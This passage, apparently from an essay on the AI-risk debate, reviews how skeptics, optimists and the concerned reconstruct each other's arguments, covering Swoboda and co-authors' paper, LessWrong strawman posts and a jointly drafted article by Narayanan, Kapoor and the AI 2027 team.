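
The conclusion, that people can prevent the disaster, is also weaker than what skeptics usually mean. The paper notes that Bengio and the organizers of the pause letter agree with it. Pinker and the others presumably think people will intervene, or at least probably will. Their version therefore needs another premise about how companies and governments behave, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

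Swoboda and his co-authors also find that the other two arguments fall short. They say the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms lacks evidence. The third argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness or malice, so we should work on those and needn't study takeover scenarios. They agree that reducing these failings would help, but say we may have to study the scenarios to know which failings matter.

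They write that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", and they don't attribute the complete arguments to anyone. This is a reasonable way to test an argument, but refuting the rebuilt argument doesn't yet refute Pinker. They also quote Eric Schmidt as saying in 2016 that people would simply turn dangerous computers off, and mention that by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk.

### Fewer attempts in the other direction

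Skeptics and optimists have published fewer careful versions of the case for AI risk. *AI Doomer Doublethink* offers a "best version", but only the most pessimistic of the concerned could accept it. LeCun summarized the coffee robot argument accurately, but only in a few lines of a comment thread. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were paid to write theirs.

This doesn't necessarily mean that skeptics are less fair. Someone who thinks a danger is tiny has little reason to spend months improving the argument for it. The concerned also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and have no agreed version of their case, which makes it harder for skeptics to state. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that she was confused about why a community that loves explicit reasoning had taken so long to write its argument out carefully. She praised the philosopher Joseph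 Carlsmith for doing so in much more detail than she had.

### A model that optimists didn't recognize

The LessWrong post *My mental model of AI optimist opinions* sets out what optimists supposedly believe and asks them for corrections. The writer says he disagrees with every sentence of the account and calls it "a sort of strawman" that he deliberately exaggerated.

His imaginary optimist says that AI will "clearly" soon surpass humanity "in every way", that people can control it by asking it to do good things, and that developers have "thoroughly stamped out" serious deception. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who put the risk at about 1% and call it worth considering, would have to reject at least some of these claims.

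An optimist who replied to the post called its model "quite caricatured" but "not utterly deranged". This reader had become more optimistic mainly because aligning AI seems to require much less of the complexity of human values than people once thought, and because methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned seem surprisingly useful. The post contains neither reason.

Another reader asked why he hadn't written a steelman, and suggested removing the strong words. He answered that straw men and steelmen are the same thing, and that the label "strawman" at least stops people from overestimating the result. He has a point, since people who write steelmen often assume they have understood the other side. But in *Knocking Down My AI Optimist Strawman*, he refuted his own sentences one by one and didn't discuss the two reasons the optimist gave.

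von Wendt (2023), in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, made a different mistake. He was reacting to an initiative by Belrose and Pope called AI Optimism. He left their arguments to people better qualified to judge them and wrote about optimism as an attitude, describing how his own had helped him start a company and write a novel. But Belrose and Pope use the word mainly for their belief that alignment is easy. That belief could be false, but whether they are cheerful people has nothing to do with it.

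### Why the joint article worked

Most of these writers didn't need the agreement of the people they described to publish. The optimist who found the LessWrong model caricatured could only say so afterwards. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team could each change any sentence about themselves before publication. Each side also had to let the other explain where it disagreed, so neither could make its opponents sound more reasonable by leaving out what they thought.

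Definitions and dates also helped, because they made the forecast about new science specific enough to be proved wrong. People could easily have signed a statement like "AI will be transformative," but no one could have checked it.

Joint drafting takes months and needs opponents who are willing to talk, which rules out many people in this debate. It is easier for people to publish their own views in a form that others can quote. Scott Alexander did this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted him. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

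A reader of the joint article asked each side what evidence from the next two or three years would most change its mind. The article doesn't say, but both sides wrote that they were working together on measurements to show which of their two futures was arriving.
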